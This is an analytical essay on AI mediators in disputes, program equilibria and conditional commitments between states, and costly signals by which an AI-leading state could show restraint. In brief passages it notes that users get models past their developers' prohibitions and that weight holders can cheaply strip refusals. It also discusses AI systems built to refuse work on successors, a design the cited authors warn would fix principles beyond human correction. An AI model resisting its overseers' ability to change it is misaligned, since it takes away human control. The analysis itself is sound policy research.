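*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a harder test, in which mediators handled a live dispute. In the study, 164 people in the United States each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by an AI model. The buyer claimed that the wrong jersey had arrived, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show what mattered most to them. A deal that scored well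 earned the seller a bonus of up to $3, and walking away earned none. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 59 had no mediator, and 50 had a human mediator, who was another worker from the same online platform and not a professional.

The AI mediator was good at finding trades. The average seller put 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, while the buyer put 57 on the refund and 14 on keeping the review up. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, their combined score on these two issues is 57 + 30 = 87. If there is no refund and the review stays up, it is 39 + 14 = 53. The AI mediator suggested trades at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, and the human mediators at 7 per cent. The AI tended to spell out complete packages, whereas the human mediators were more likely to say that both sides would have to compromise.

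When the two sides' priorities differed most, and they therefore had the most to gain from trades, disputes with the AI mediator ended with higher combined scores than disputes with a human one. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were novices, and the comparison did not include disputes without a mediator.

The evidence on emotion is clearer. Another AI model scored each message for emotion on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on average after the AI mediator spoke. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke, or at comparable moments in conversations without a mediator. However, the scoring is rough, since the model's scores matched human readers' ratings only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear.

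Calmer sellers did not clearly reach more settlements. Talks broke down in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. A trial would need about 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of seven points. The AI buyer may also have made agreement harder than a person would have. In an earlier dataset where people played out the same dispute, only about one in five ended without a deal.

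Hale and other colleagues had earlier shown a language model transcripts of such disputes and asked what it would have said as mediator. Outside raters preferred its messages to those of novice mediators. In a follow-up, human mediators who happened to act as the model would have advised got better results, but that may be because good judgement led them both to act that way and to get better results.

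The Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to use AI mediators on political questions. Bergen and Kraus write that a language model drafts group statements for people discussing a social or political issue, and the system ranks the drafts by predicting how much each person would like them. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) also used language models to lead discussions towards consensus, and found that GPT-4 was best at bringing participants' opinions into line with its own proposals.

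Delegations drafting a joint statement could use a tool like the Habermas Machine to try out many wordings quickly. But a government that signs a statement may have to act on it, while people who endorse one on a public issue give nothing up. The result from Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles would also worry governments, because each side would want to know whom a system favours when it brings people round to its own proposals.

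### Information that one side conceals

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would reduce each state's payoff by 10. B wins a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is weak. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights.

Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to a strong B and 30 − 10 = 20 to a weak one. If A offers 50, B always accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets 40 − 10 = 30. B has a 60 per cent chance of being weak, so the lower offer is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 to A on average. A therefore offers 20, and war follows 40 per cent of the time. A would offer 50 only if it thought B had a less than 40 per cent chance of being weak.

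A mediator that only asks B about its strength and reports the answer changes nothing. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a state with an incentive to bluff to the other side also has an incentive to bluff to the mediator. Here a weak B would get 50 instead of 20 if A believed its claim to be strong, so A ignores the report and still offers 20.

Mediators can have their own sources, such as intelligence services or conversations with third countries. Suppose the mediator's sources are right 80 per cent of the time. If the mediator reported honestly, A would offer 50 when told that B was strong and 20 when told that B was weak. War would then happen only when B was strong and the sources were wrong, which is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent of the time.

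But a mediator that cares only about peace will not report honestly. When its sources indicate that B is weak, there is still a one in seven chance that B is strong. If the mediator tells A that B is weak, A offers 20 and runs that risk of war. If it tells A that B is strong, A offers 50 and there is no risk. The mediator will therefore always say B is strong, so A will ignore it, and the chance of war returns to 40 per cent. Kydd reaches this conclusion by the same reasoning, in a model where B conceals its cost of fighting rather than its strength.

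A can believe a mediator that also wants A to do well. Suppose the mediator would lose 10 if there were a war and values each unit of the prize that A gets at 0.1. If its sources indicate that B is weak, telling A so gets A about 74 units on average, including what A could expect to win in a war. That is worth 7.4 to the mediator, or 6 after subtracting 1.4 for the risk of war. Calling B strong would get A only 50 units, worth 5 to the mediator, so the mediator does better by telling the truth.

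Kydd uses this to explain one failed mediation and one successful one. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to see Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, while NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Russia leaned towards Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate the danger, and Milosevic accepted NATO's proposals. Some scholars doubt that the threat of invasion was decisive.

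Lying can also harm a mediator that favours neither side. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, builds on Kydd's model and argues that democratic governments are more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose deception.

An AI mediator would face the same doubts. The Chinese government would probably assume that a system from an American company favoured the United States, and would have good reason to ignore its warnings about American resolve. The American government might believe what the system told it about China, but the system would then be acting as an intelligence adviser, and would need to know something about China that American officials did not. Kydd notes that mediators who favour one side often have little new to tell it about the other. The approach of Crescenzi and colleagues looks more promising for a machine. Both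 governments could keep a sealed record of everything the system told either of them and open it at an agreed date, so that its developers would face consequences for any lie.

The risk of war disappears if the mediator can check B's strength for itself and must follow a disclosure rule that both sides accepted beforehand. If the rule is to report exactly what it finds, A offers 50 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one, and either type accepts. Without a rule, the mediator could say B is strong whatever it found, and A would again have to guess B's strength.

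Other rules also prevent war but divide the benefit differently. For example, the mediator could describe a weak B as strong in up to four cases out of nine. At most 40 per cent of the Bs it called strong would then be weak, so A would have no reason to risk the lower offer.

| What the mediator does | Chance of war | A's average result | Weak B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that A believes | 40% | 60 | 20 |
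| Leans towards A and has sources that are right 80% of the time | 8% | 62.8 | 26 |
| Checks B and reports exactly | 0% | 68 | 20 |
| Checks B and calls four in nine weak Bs strong | 0% | 60 | 33.3 |

War would destroy 20 in total and happens 40 per cent of the time without a mediator, so preventing it saves 8 on average. All of that saving goes to A under exact reporting and to a weak B under the lenient rule. A strong B gets 50 in every row, so it gains nothing by letting an inspector see its secrets. A could win its agreement by offering more, and would still average 66 if it offered 55 to every B that passed the check as strong.

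An AI inspector could appeal to states because it could examine secret material, report a one-word finding and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember the material. The inspected state might be able to fool the AI with staged evidence, which is a verification problem.

AI that advises only one side can make war more likely. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues built a negotiation coach that suggested tactics to sellers as they bargained, and it raised their profits by nearly 60 per cent. In the example, a cautious A that offers 50 never has to fight. A coach that maximised A's average result would recommend offering 20, which would raise that average from 50 to 60 but also raise the chance of war from zero to 40 per cent.

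### Mediators that follow a published rule

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a mediator with no power, no independent sources and no way to check anything. Each side conceals its strength from the other and reports it to the mediator in private. The mediator then proposes a split or gives up, following a rule that both sides know. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turns this model into a game for experimental subjects.

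Two players share 100, and war shrinks it to 70. Players of equal strength get 35 each in a war, and a strong player takes all 70 from a weak one. In one version each player is as likely to be strong as weak. If somebody simply proposed an equal split, strong players would refuse it, because war is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 35 = 52.5 to them on average. Only pairs of weak players would settle, and three pairs in four would fight. The mediator can do much better with this rule:

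- If both players report that they are weak, it proposes 50 each.
- If one reports strength and the other weakness, it proposes 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times out of eight, and 50 each otherwise.
- If both report strength, it proposes 50 each half the time, and otherwise it gives up and they fight.

A strong player who gets a proposal of 50 cannot tell what the opponent reported. The opponent is weak with probability 3/7, so war is worth an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, and the player may as well accept. A weak player gets 43.75 on average whether it reports honestly or claims to be strong, so it may as well be honest. Claiming strength wins more from weak opponents but sometimes leads to war with a strong one. War happens only when both players are strong, and then only half the time, so it happens one time in eight overall.

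Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents war as well as an arbitrator who could enforce decisions. When war is destructive or the uncertainty is large, it also does better than one or two rounds of direct talks. But the mediator must be willing to give up at times, even after both sides have told it they are strong and would accept 50. Hörner and colleagues concede that if it cannot commit to that, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Kydd objects to this whole family of models on the same ground. He writes that "the mediator here is really an automaton", whereas a real mediator wants to prevent conflict and would not give up when a deal is within reach. A computer program, however, would have no difficulty following the rule.

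Casella and colleagues tested a computer mediator. They told all the players its rule and compared the results with those of players who sent messages directly to each other. Players were more honest with the computer, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but they did not reach peace more often.

One reason the computer mediator did no better than direct talks is that its best rule leaves no margin for error. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, so war is worth 50.3 instead of 50 and fighting becomes the better choice. In the laboratory, not all strong players fought, but enough of them rejected proposals to cancel the mediator's advantage. Many combinations of behaviour also reduce each player's earnings only slightly while producing a lot of conflict. Two thirds of the weak players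 lost no more than 5 per cent of what their best strategy would have earned. Casella and colleagues also tried a version with fewer strong players, in which the mediator's rule did not depend on hiding the opponent's report, and the computer still did no better than direct talks.

The subjects were mostly students playing for small sums, whereas a government could hire people to study the rule. But governments also make mistakes, and a mechanism that fails after a small mistake is a poor way to avoid war. A simpler experiment by Blume and colleagues, in which only one player had a secret, did find moderate gains from mediation.

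Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator who relies on the parties' own reports cannot improve on direct talks when each side's secret is its cost of fighting rather than its strength. The rule above works by keeping a strong player unsure whether it would win, and not knowing the opponent's costs doesn't create that doubt. Such a mediator would therefore not have helped in the first section's example, where B's cost of war was either 5 or 25.

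### The record of human mediation between states

According to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite, mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001 and in 46 per cent of those between 1990 and 2001. Some studies link mediation to better outcomes. Kydd cites Dixon's finding, from 640 disputes between states after the Second World War, that disputes with mediation and communication were less likely to escalate. He also cites Walter's estimate that governments and rebels in civil wars are 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one.

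Mediated settlements may not last. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) argues from crises between 1918 and 2001 that mediators help the parties find and agree on terms in the short run, but leave them with less durable agreements than they would have reached alone. A mediator can create artificial incentives to settle, such as promises of aid, but the terms stop suiting the parties as its influence fades and their demands change. In *The Mediation Dilemma*, he credits mediation with a strong record of reducing hostilities but stresses the same long-term limits. His cases include the 1993 Arusha Accords for Rwanda, which collapsed into genocide the following year. His reasoning is worrying for an AI race, where the balance of power could change much faster than in most of the crises he studied.

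These comparisons are all hard to interpret because mediators do not enter crises at random. Suppose that mediation has no effect, and that out of 100 crises, 50 are hard ones with a 60 per cent chance of relapse and 50 are easy ones with a 20 per cent chance. If mediators handle 40 of the hard crises and 10 of the easy ones, 52 per cent of the mediated crises relapse, against 28 per cent of the others, so mediation looks harmful. Mediation can also look better than it is in the short run, because governments that accept a mediator may already be looking for a way out of the crisis. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the number of deaths, but not easily for how much each side privately wanted a deal.

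The mediator's methods also seem to matter. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared facilitation (helping the parties communicate), formulation (proposing terms) and manipulation (using rewards and threats). Manipulation did most to bring about formal agreements and end crises, while facilitation did most to produce lasting reductions in tension. Social Science Space (2012) reports that Beardsley also found that heavy-handed mediation has the sharpest trade-off between quick results and lasting peace, and that groups of mediators and intergovernmental organisations do relatively poorly in the long run. *Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021) disputes the trade-off, arguing that the theories behind it either don't imply later instability or depend on unrealistic assumptions.

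AI could help with facilitation and formulation, but it has no aid to offer and no troops to guarantee a border. If Beardsley and colleagues are right, an AI mediator working alone would do less than a great power to stop a crisis, but might do more to improve relations over the years. It could also stay involved after the signing, when a foreign minister has to move on to other crises. It could propose new terms as circumstances changed, though states would be free to ignore its advice.

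### What carries over from chat disputes to governments

The ability to find trades probably carries over best to negotiations between states, because it depends more on the structure of a dispute than on who is arguing. If two governments negotiate over ten issues, such as chip exports, inspections and limits on training, with three possible outcomes for each, there are 59,049 possible packages. Unlike a delegation, a program can score every package for both sides, but only if it knows what each side wants. The mediators in the experiment by Hale and Gratch could see both sides' preferences, and the sellers were paid according to the preferences they had stated. A government has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much each concession would hurt.

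The effect on emotions is less likely to carry over to ordinary negotiations. The sellers were typing to a stranger while emotions were high, whereas governments mostly negotiate through officials who clear their words with colleagues. Calming people might matter more in a crisis, when leaders have little time or sleep, but a dispute over a jersey is not evidence of that. Hale and Gratch, whose participants all lived in the United States, also warn that language models may take an overly Western view of a dispute. In talks between the United States and China, that bias would be enough for a mediator to lose its credibility in Beijing.

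People in a family or consumer dispute may have to choose between an AI mediator and none, but rival great powers can call on experienced diplomats. The experiment with live mediation compared AI only with novices. AI mediators might add more in the smaller conflicts that can draw great powers in, since more than half of all crises had no mediator even in the 1990s. In some of those crises a party refused mediation, and it might have refused an AI mediator too. But a leader who would lose face by inviting a foreign mediator might be willing to consult a program in private.

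The closest evidence on the information problem is the laboratory game of Casella and colleagues, which gives little reason to expect that a program would help if it only collected reports and made proposals. In the worked example, the risk of war fell when the mediator brought in knowledge of its own, and disappeared only when it could inspect B. Research on how to let a system examine military secrets without leaking them therefore looks like a better use of money than improving how it converses.

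## How states could make promises about AI credible

A mediator cannot help when a state that is about to become much stronger has no way to bind itself to its promises, as in the earlier example of preventive war. The possible remedies can be tested on a smaller version of that example, in which A is the state growing stronger.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 in each of four periods, or 400 in all. If they go to war, each side loses 10 and the winner gets the prize in every remaining period. A would have a 0.5 chance of winning today, but by the second period it will have an AI system that raises that chance to 0.9.

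If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190. If it waits, it can get at most 140, which is all 100 from the first period plus 40 of the remaining 300, because A could by then expect 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 from war and would accept no less. B therefore attacks, although a binding split that gave it between 190 and 210 would leave both better off than war.

At the middle of that range, A lets B have the whole prize in the first period and promises it 100 of the 300 that remain, so each ends up with 200. In the second period, A can keep its promise and get 200, or attack and expect 260. B can foresee this, so the promise reassures B only if A would lose a further 60 by attacking, or if A can no longer attack.

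If war did 35 or more in damage to each side, B would wait even without a promise. Nuclear weapons keep the damage far above that for great powers today, but the problem would return if A's new system let it fight later with almost no damage to itself.

### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have worked on a related problem, in which both sides must promise at once. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cautious countries get 60 each and two that accelerate get 50 each, but one that accelerates alone gets 66 and leaves the other with 34. A promise of caution by one side alone is useless, because the other would accelerate to get the 66. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes this point about prisoner's dilemmas in general. Each country needs a credible way to promise caution on the condition that the other is cautious too.

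*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes one way to make such promises credible. Each player submits a computer program that will act for it, and because programs are text, each program can read the other. Suppose both countries submit a program that stays at the baseline pace if the other program is identical to it and accelerates otherwise. Both stay cautious and get 60. A country that submits anything else faces a rival that accelerates, so it can get at most 50. Since neither country gains by submitting a different program, the pair is stable and is called a program equilibrium.

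Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could reach in the original game, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to make its result as low as possible. In the race that minimum is 50. So a pair of programs is also stable if the first country accelerates one time in four and the second never does, which gives average results of 61.5 and 53.5. The theorem does not determine which bargain the countries should choose, so two governments would still have to negotiate the text of the program.

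Tennenholtz's program is also brittle because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A single extra comma in one country's program would start the race. Later designs loosen this requirement. Oesterheld's program is cautious with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the rival's program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other, one inside the next, until a simulated program happens to be cautious. The program simulating it is then cautious too, and so on back to the original programs. If the small probability is 5 per cent, a country that always accelerates against such a program gets 50.8 on average, well short of 60.

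Another design cooperates only if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if they search long enough for proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that programs can read each other completely. In its experiments, each program gets only a partial picture of the other, and clearer pictures sustain more cooperation. This is somewhat encouraging for governments, which will never see all of a rival's system. But in the experiments the picture always comes from the program that is actually running, whereas a government would doubt that its rival was showing it the system in use.

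None of this solves A and B's problem. A could publish a program that hands over 100 of the remaining 300, and B could read every line of it, but in the second period A would gain 60 by switching it off. Tennenholtz's players cannot switch off their programs, because a program is final once submitted.

### Showing a secret only to a partner who has promised not to misuse it

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the same idea to private information. In its example, one country could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack.

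In the example from the previous section, A offers B 20 out of 100, which a weak B accepts, while a strong B fights and gets 50. Suppose A would offer 55 if it knew B was strong, but B also has a weak point in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place would gain A 5 and cost B 15, while an attack on the wrong one would cost A 8, so A does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors could confirm that B is strong, but they would also reveal the weak point. A strong B that let them in would get 55 − 15 = 40, less than the 50 it gets by fighting, so it keeps them out and fights.

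Now suppose each side acts through a program that can read the other's program before anyone reveals anything. B's program admits A's inspectors only if A's program will offer 55 and not exploit the weak point. If A submits such a program, a strong B gets 55 instead of 50, and A gets 45 instead of the 30 it could expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these make every efficient outcome attainable, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it. The mediators in the previous section could not achieve this because they had to give a weak state no reason to lie. With these programs, a weak state cannot lie because its disclosures can be checked. DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version that does not require identical programs and leaves only a little room for cheating. If the largest possible payoff is 100 and the program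 cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2.

Reading a program might reveal the secret it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed box in which copies of the two AI agents inspect each other and report only what both programs allow. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything more. They acknowledge that no human institution or AI system today has the transparency and ability to commit that their results assume, and they offer the framework as an ideal to work towards. The framework could help prevent wars that start from secrets, but B's fear of a stronger A doesn't come from a secret.

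### Making a clash cheaper

Sometimes states cannot agree on who should give way. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the dispute to a representative, which could be an AI system. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the countries can change the instructions they give in a way that leaves both better off however the representatives play. They call this a safe Pareto improvement, after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that benefits some and harms nobody.

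Suppose that if only one country claims the desert, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, they share it and get 50 each. If both claim it, they send armies and each loses 20. Each representative does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other's choice, each claims the desert five times in seven.

The countries could tell their representatives to send unarmed patrols instead, so that each side would lose only 2 in a clash. But representatives who knew that a clash did little harm would almost always press their claim. So the countries also tell them to treat a clash of patrols as if it were as bad as a war. The game then looks the same to the representatives as before, so they play it the same way, but the countries suffer less if there is a clash.

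| Instructions to both representatives | How often both claim | Average result for each country |
|---|---|---|
| Use armies | 51% | 14.3 |
| Use patrols and count a clash at its real cost | 92% | 1.9 |
| Use patrols and count a clash as a war | 51% | 23.5 |

If the representatives treat the two games alike, the last set of instructions is better than the first however they play. But simple disarmament can leave both countries worse off than having armies does, as the middle row shows.

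Both countries also have to give the new instructions, because if only one did, the other's army would meet only patrols and take the desert. They could enforce this by having each representative read the other's instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that need less trust because anyone watching the game can see a breach. One kind is a promise never to take certain actions, such as sending the army, which a satellite could detect. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs can instead renegotiate when their demands would otherwise conflict.

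A mock war would be A and B's equivalent of a patrol. They could draw lots for the whole 400, but Powell's objection to lotteries applies. If B won, A could take the 400 back by force in the second period.

### Why governments rarely meet the conditions

These results assume that the rival can read the program, that its owner cannot overrule or replace it, and that no second system makes the real decisions. Each condition is hard for a government to meet.

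Modern AI systems are neural networks, and any commitments they hold are encoded in billions of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together to make that possible. American and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to do so during a race. A state that opened its best system to a rival would also give away much of what the two were racing for.

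Delegating a decision to a program does not bind a president who can switch the program off. A program that nobody could switch off might take the country into a war by mistake, and few leaders would accept that risk. Even if one did, the state could run an unconstrained system in a hidden data centre, which would make the published program a decoy.

Delegating smaller decisions to AI looks more feasible. Two navies could agree on how their patrol drones respond to each other, and each could watch for breaches at sea. This arrangement would resemble the desert game and might prevent some clashes, but it would not reassure a state that expected to lose its independence within a few years.

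### The rush to commit first

Better ways to make commitments can also lead to more of the incompatible vows described in the first section, because each side wants to lock in its demand before the other does. In the four-period example, suppose a reliable method of commitment appears and the states could agree to split the total equally, with 200 each. Before they agree, either state can lock in a demand for 205. If only one does, it gets 205 and the other settles for 195. If both do, their demands add up to 410 when only 400 is available, and the resulting war leaves each with 190.

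A state that locks in a commitment gains 5 if its rival has not yet done so and loses 5 if its rival has. So each state will commit if it thinks the chance that the other has already committed is below one half. If a state can make a commitment faster than its rival can verify it, both may commit before either learns that the other has.

Conditional promises are safer than unconditional ones because no state gains by committing first. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that AI could help develop languages for writing commitment contracts. It also mentions assurance contracts for nuclear disarmament, which would bind each state only once enough others had signed. Research on conditional commitments is therefore more valuable than research that only makes commitments firmer or quicker.

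### Costly signals of restraint

Governments have older ways of making promises believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could use them to convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call the use of such an advantage to destroy another state's sovereignty "trampling". They say governments should weigh restraint against other ways to avoid a preventive war, such as keeping the balance of AI capabilities even, but do not claim that it is the best one.

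Companies lead American AI development, not the government. But Patell and Guest argue that the government may buy the most dangerous capabilities or form closer ties with the companies, and that adversaries may assume the two are closely connected anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as part of American state power.

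The political scientist Quek divides costly signals into four kinds, according to when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later behaviour matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
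| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit held by a third party |

A state can use sunk costs to show that it is ready to fight, because a determined state gains more from being believed than a bluffing one. Sunk costs don't work for showing restraint, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one if others believe it is restrained. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is aggressive and would attack in the second period, or restrained and would keep its promise. An aggressive A gets 260 if B waits and 190 if B attacks now, so it would give up as much as 70 to persuade B to wait. A restrained A gets 200 if B waits and 190 if B attacks, so it would give up no more than 10. An aggressive A would therefore give up any amount that a restrained A would, and B would learn nothing from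 seeing A do so. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Costs that depend on A's behaviour can reassure B if they are big enough. If breaking the promise costs A at least 60, even an aggressive A will keep its word, so B doesn't need to find out whether A is aggressive. This is the main result of Patell and Guest's formal models for tied hands and for deposits. The signal reassures B by changing A's incentives. It reveals A's intentions only in a special case, when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold an advantage and leave it unused.

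A penalty of 60 may be hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the breach had turned out well. Foreign governments can punish a state in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need those dealings. A ruined reputation would still do it some harm, but probably not enough to make it keep its promise. Patell and Guest do cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of punishment made assurances more credible.

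### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two problems with every measure of this kind. The first is the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial to the state that later has to pay it. Suppose that A's AI system also makes the economy grow, so the prize is worth 1,000 in each of the last three periods. The total is now 3,100, and an equal split gives A 1,550. War in the second period is worth 0.9 × 3,000 − 10 = 2,690 to A, so the penalty has to be at least 1,140, 19 times as large as before. A would have to pledge that much while its economy was still producing 100 a period.

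The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who were content with equality may want dominance once they can get it. B gets 200 if A keeps the promise. If A breaks it, B has the 100 from the first period and can expect 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 from the war, or 120 in all. Attacking now gives B 190, so B will wait only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is one in eight or less. Even if A's present government is certainly sincere, B will attack if there is a one in five chance that the next one won't be.

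Diplomacy helps a little with the problem that states' intentions can change. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but Patell and Guest note that regular meetings let each side keep checking whether the other's aims have changed, and let Washington find out whether others believe its promises. Appointing officials with a long record of caution about force would also help, although nobody knows how they would behave with so much power.

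Laws last longer than appointments. Congress could require presidents to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. It could also tighten the rules on covert action, which let presidents inform only eight of its members, and the rules on the most secret weapons programmes. A president who ignored such a law would face a stronger political backlash at home.

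But governments find ways around their own rules. Duclaux and colleagues count constitutions among the "programs" that players could submit in their games, and a constitution is readable. American law requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them, but in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya did not amount to hostilities. A bill proposed in 2014 would have covered combat operations lasting more than a week if members of the armed forces carried them out. As Patell and Guest point out, an AI-enabled first strike could take less than a week and involve no human soldiers.

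They also warn that some of these signals could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote strict rules for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were about to arrive, and speed up their own work.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

A could make an attack impossible instead of raising the penalty for it, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems could either lack the abilities needed to attack another state, or have them and refuse to use them.

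A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's AI system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems. This is similar to the idea of treaty-following AI, which would refuse to help with anything that broke a treaty its government had signed. If a state's army and laboratories depended on such systems, the systems would enforce the treaty from within, even though the government might want to break it.

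Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will follow its specification, and users often get systems to do things their developers forbade. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply stop it from refusing requests. B would therefore have to know that A's systems had the right instructions, that nobody had changed them since, and that A had no other systems.

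Even a clause that A could delete might have some value if deleting it required a public procedure. If B saw A remove the clause in the first period, B could act while the odds were still even, but a warning in the second period would come too late. So a state would have to make the procedure slow, preferably slower than its own progress in AI.

Two further difficulties involve more than one AI system. AI that only helps with ordinary science may produce inventions that A can use as weapons, and a ban wide enough to prevent this would also block useful research. AI systems also help to build their successors, so to keep the guarantee in place, each system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked it. Patell and Guest warn that this would deliberately weaken people's ability to change what AI systems aim at, an ability most safety researchers want to preserve, and that someone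 could use the same method to fix bad principles in place permanently.

States could instead build the restriction into their weapons. Active shields, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that work only in response to an attack. In the example, A could still attack with its other forces, but it would keep its promise if they gave it no more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, since war would then be worth at most 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200, the same as peace. The shields would have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, because with only a few, A's chance of winning would stay close to 90 per cent.

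An active shield has to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. The shield's owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and its rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each would also push for criteria that it secretly knew how to cheat. A weapon that stops working when it crosses into a rival's territory only has to detect its location, which is easier than recognising an attack. Governments have accepted locks on weapons before, such as the codes that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear warheads, but those codes don't stop the state itself from launching.

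### Deposits and automatic penalties

A could hand assets to a neutral third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. B would then not have to rely on anyone's anger at a broken promise. In the original example, a deposit worth 60 to A would be enough. Patell and Guest see such escrow arrangements as one of the more promising kinds of costly signal, but they identify three problems.

The first is when to return the deposit. If A got it back at the start of the second period, A could attack the next day. One answer is for A to deposit something it can keep using. For example, American companies could remotely operate AI chips housed in another country, which could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Another answer is to hold the deposit for a fixed time. If B expects to catch up by the third period, A's promise has to last only one period, and A could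 get the deposit back after that.

The second is the size of the deposit, which raises the power-shift problem again. A sum that an American government could afford today might matter little to a country with a transformed economy. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

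The third problem is theft. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals could probably take its deposit back by force. A holder ready to destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack would make this harder, because the attacker would have to overpower the holder and the victim at the same time.

An automatic version would need no third party. Evidence of a first strike would lock or wreck something the attacker values, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar device for AI would have to cope with forged evidence. A false alarm that brought back sanctions could do economic damage, but one that shut down a country's defences could invite the attack the device was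 meant to prevent.

### How much reassurance would be enough

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to demonstrate restraint to rivals who are sure that it will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. In that case, only great political effort combined with technical breakthroughs might work. They think rivals will more likely be unsure of both, and unsure whether such an advantage is possible at all.

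The one in eight threshold shows how much this helps. Suppose B is certain that A will become strong enough to break its promise, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A would then break it. For B to wait, A has to bring that figure down to 12.5 per cent, which may be beyond any set of pledges and laws. Now suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70 per cent chance that A would be the one to get it if so. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, and A needs only to reduce the 40 per cent to just under 30. New appointments, regular talks and a war powers law might together achieve that, though none would alone.

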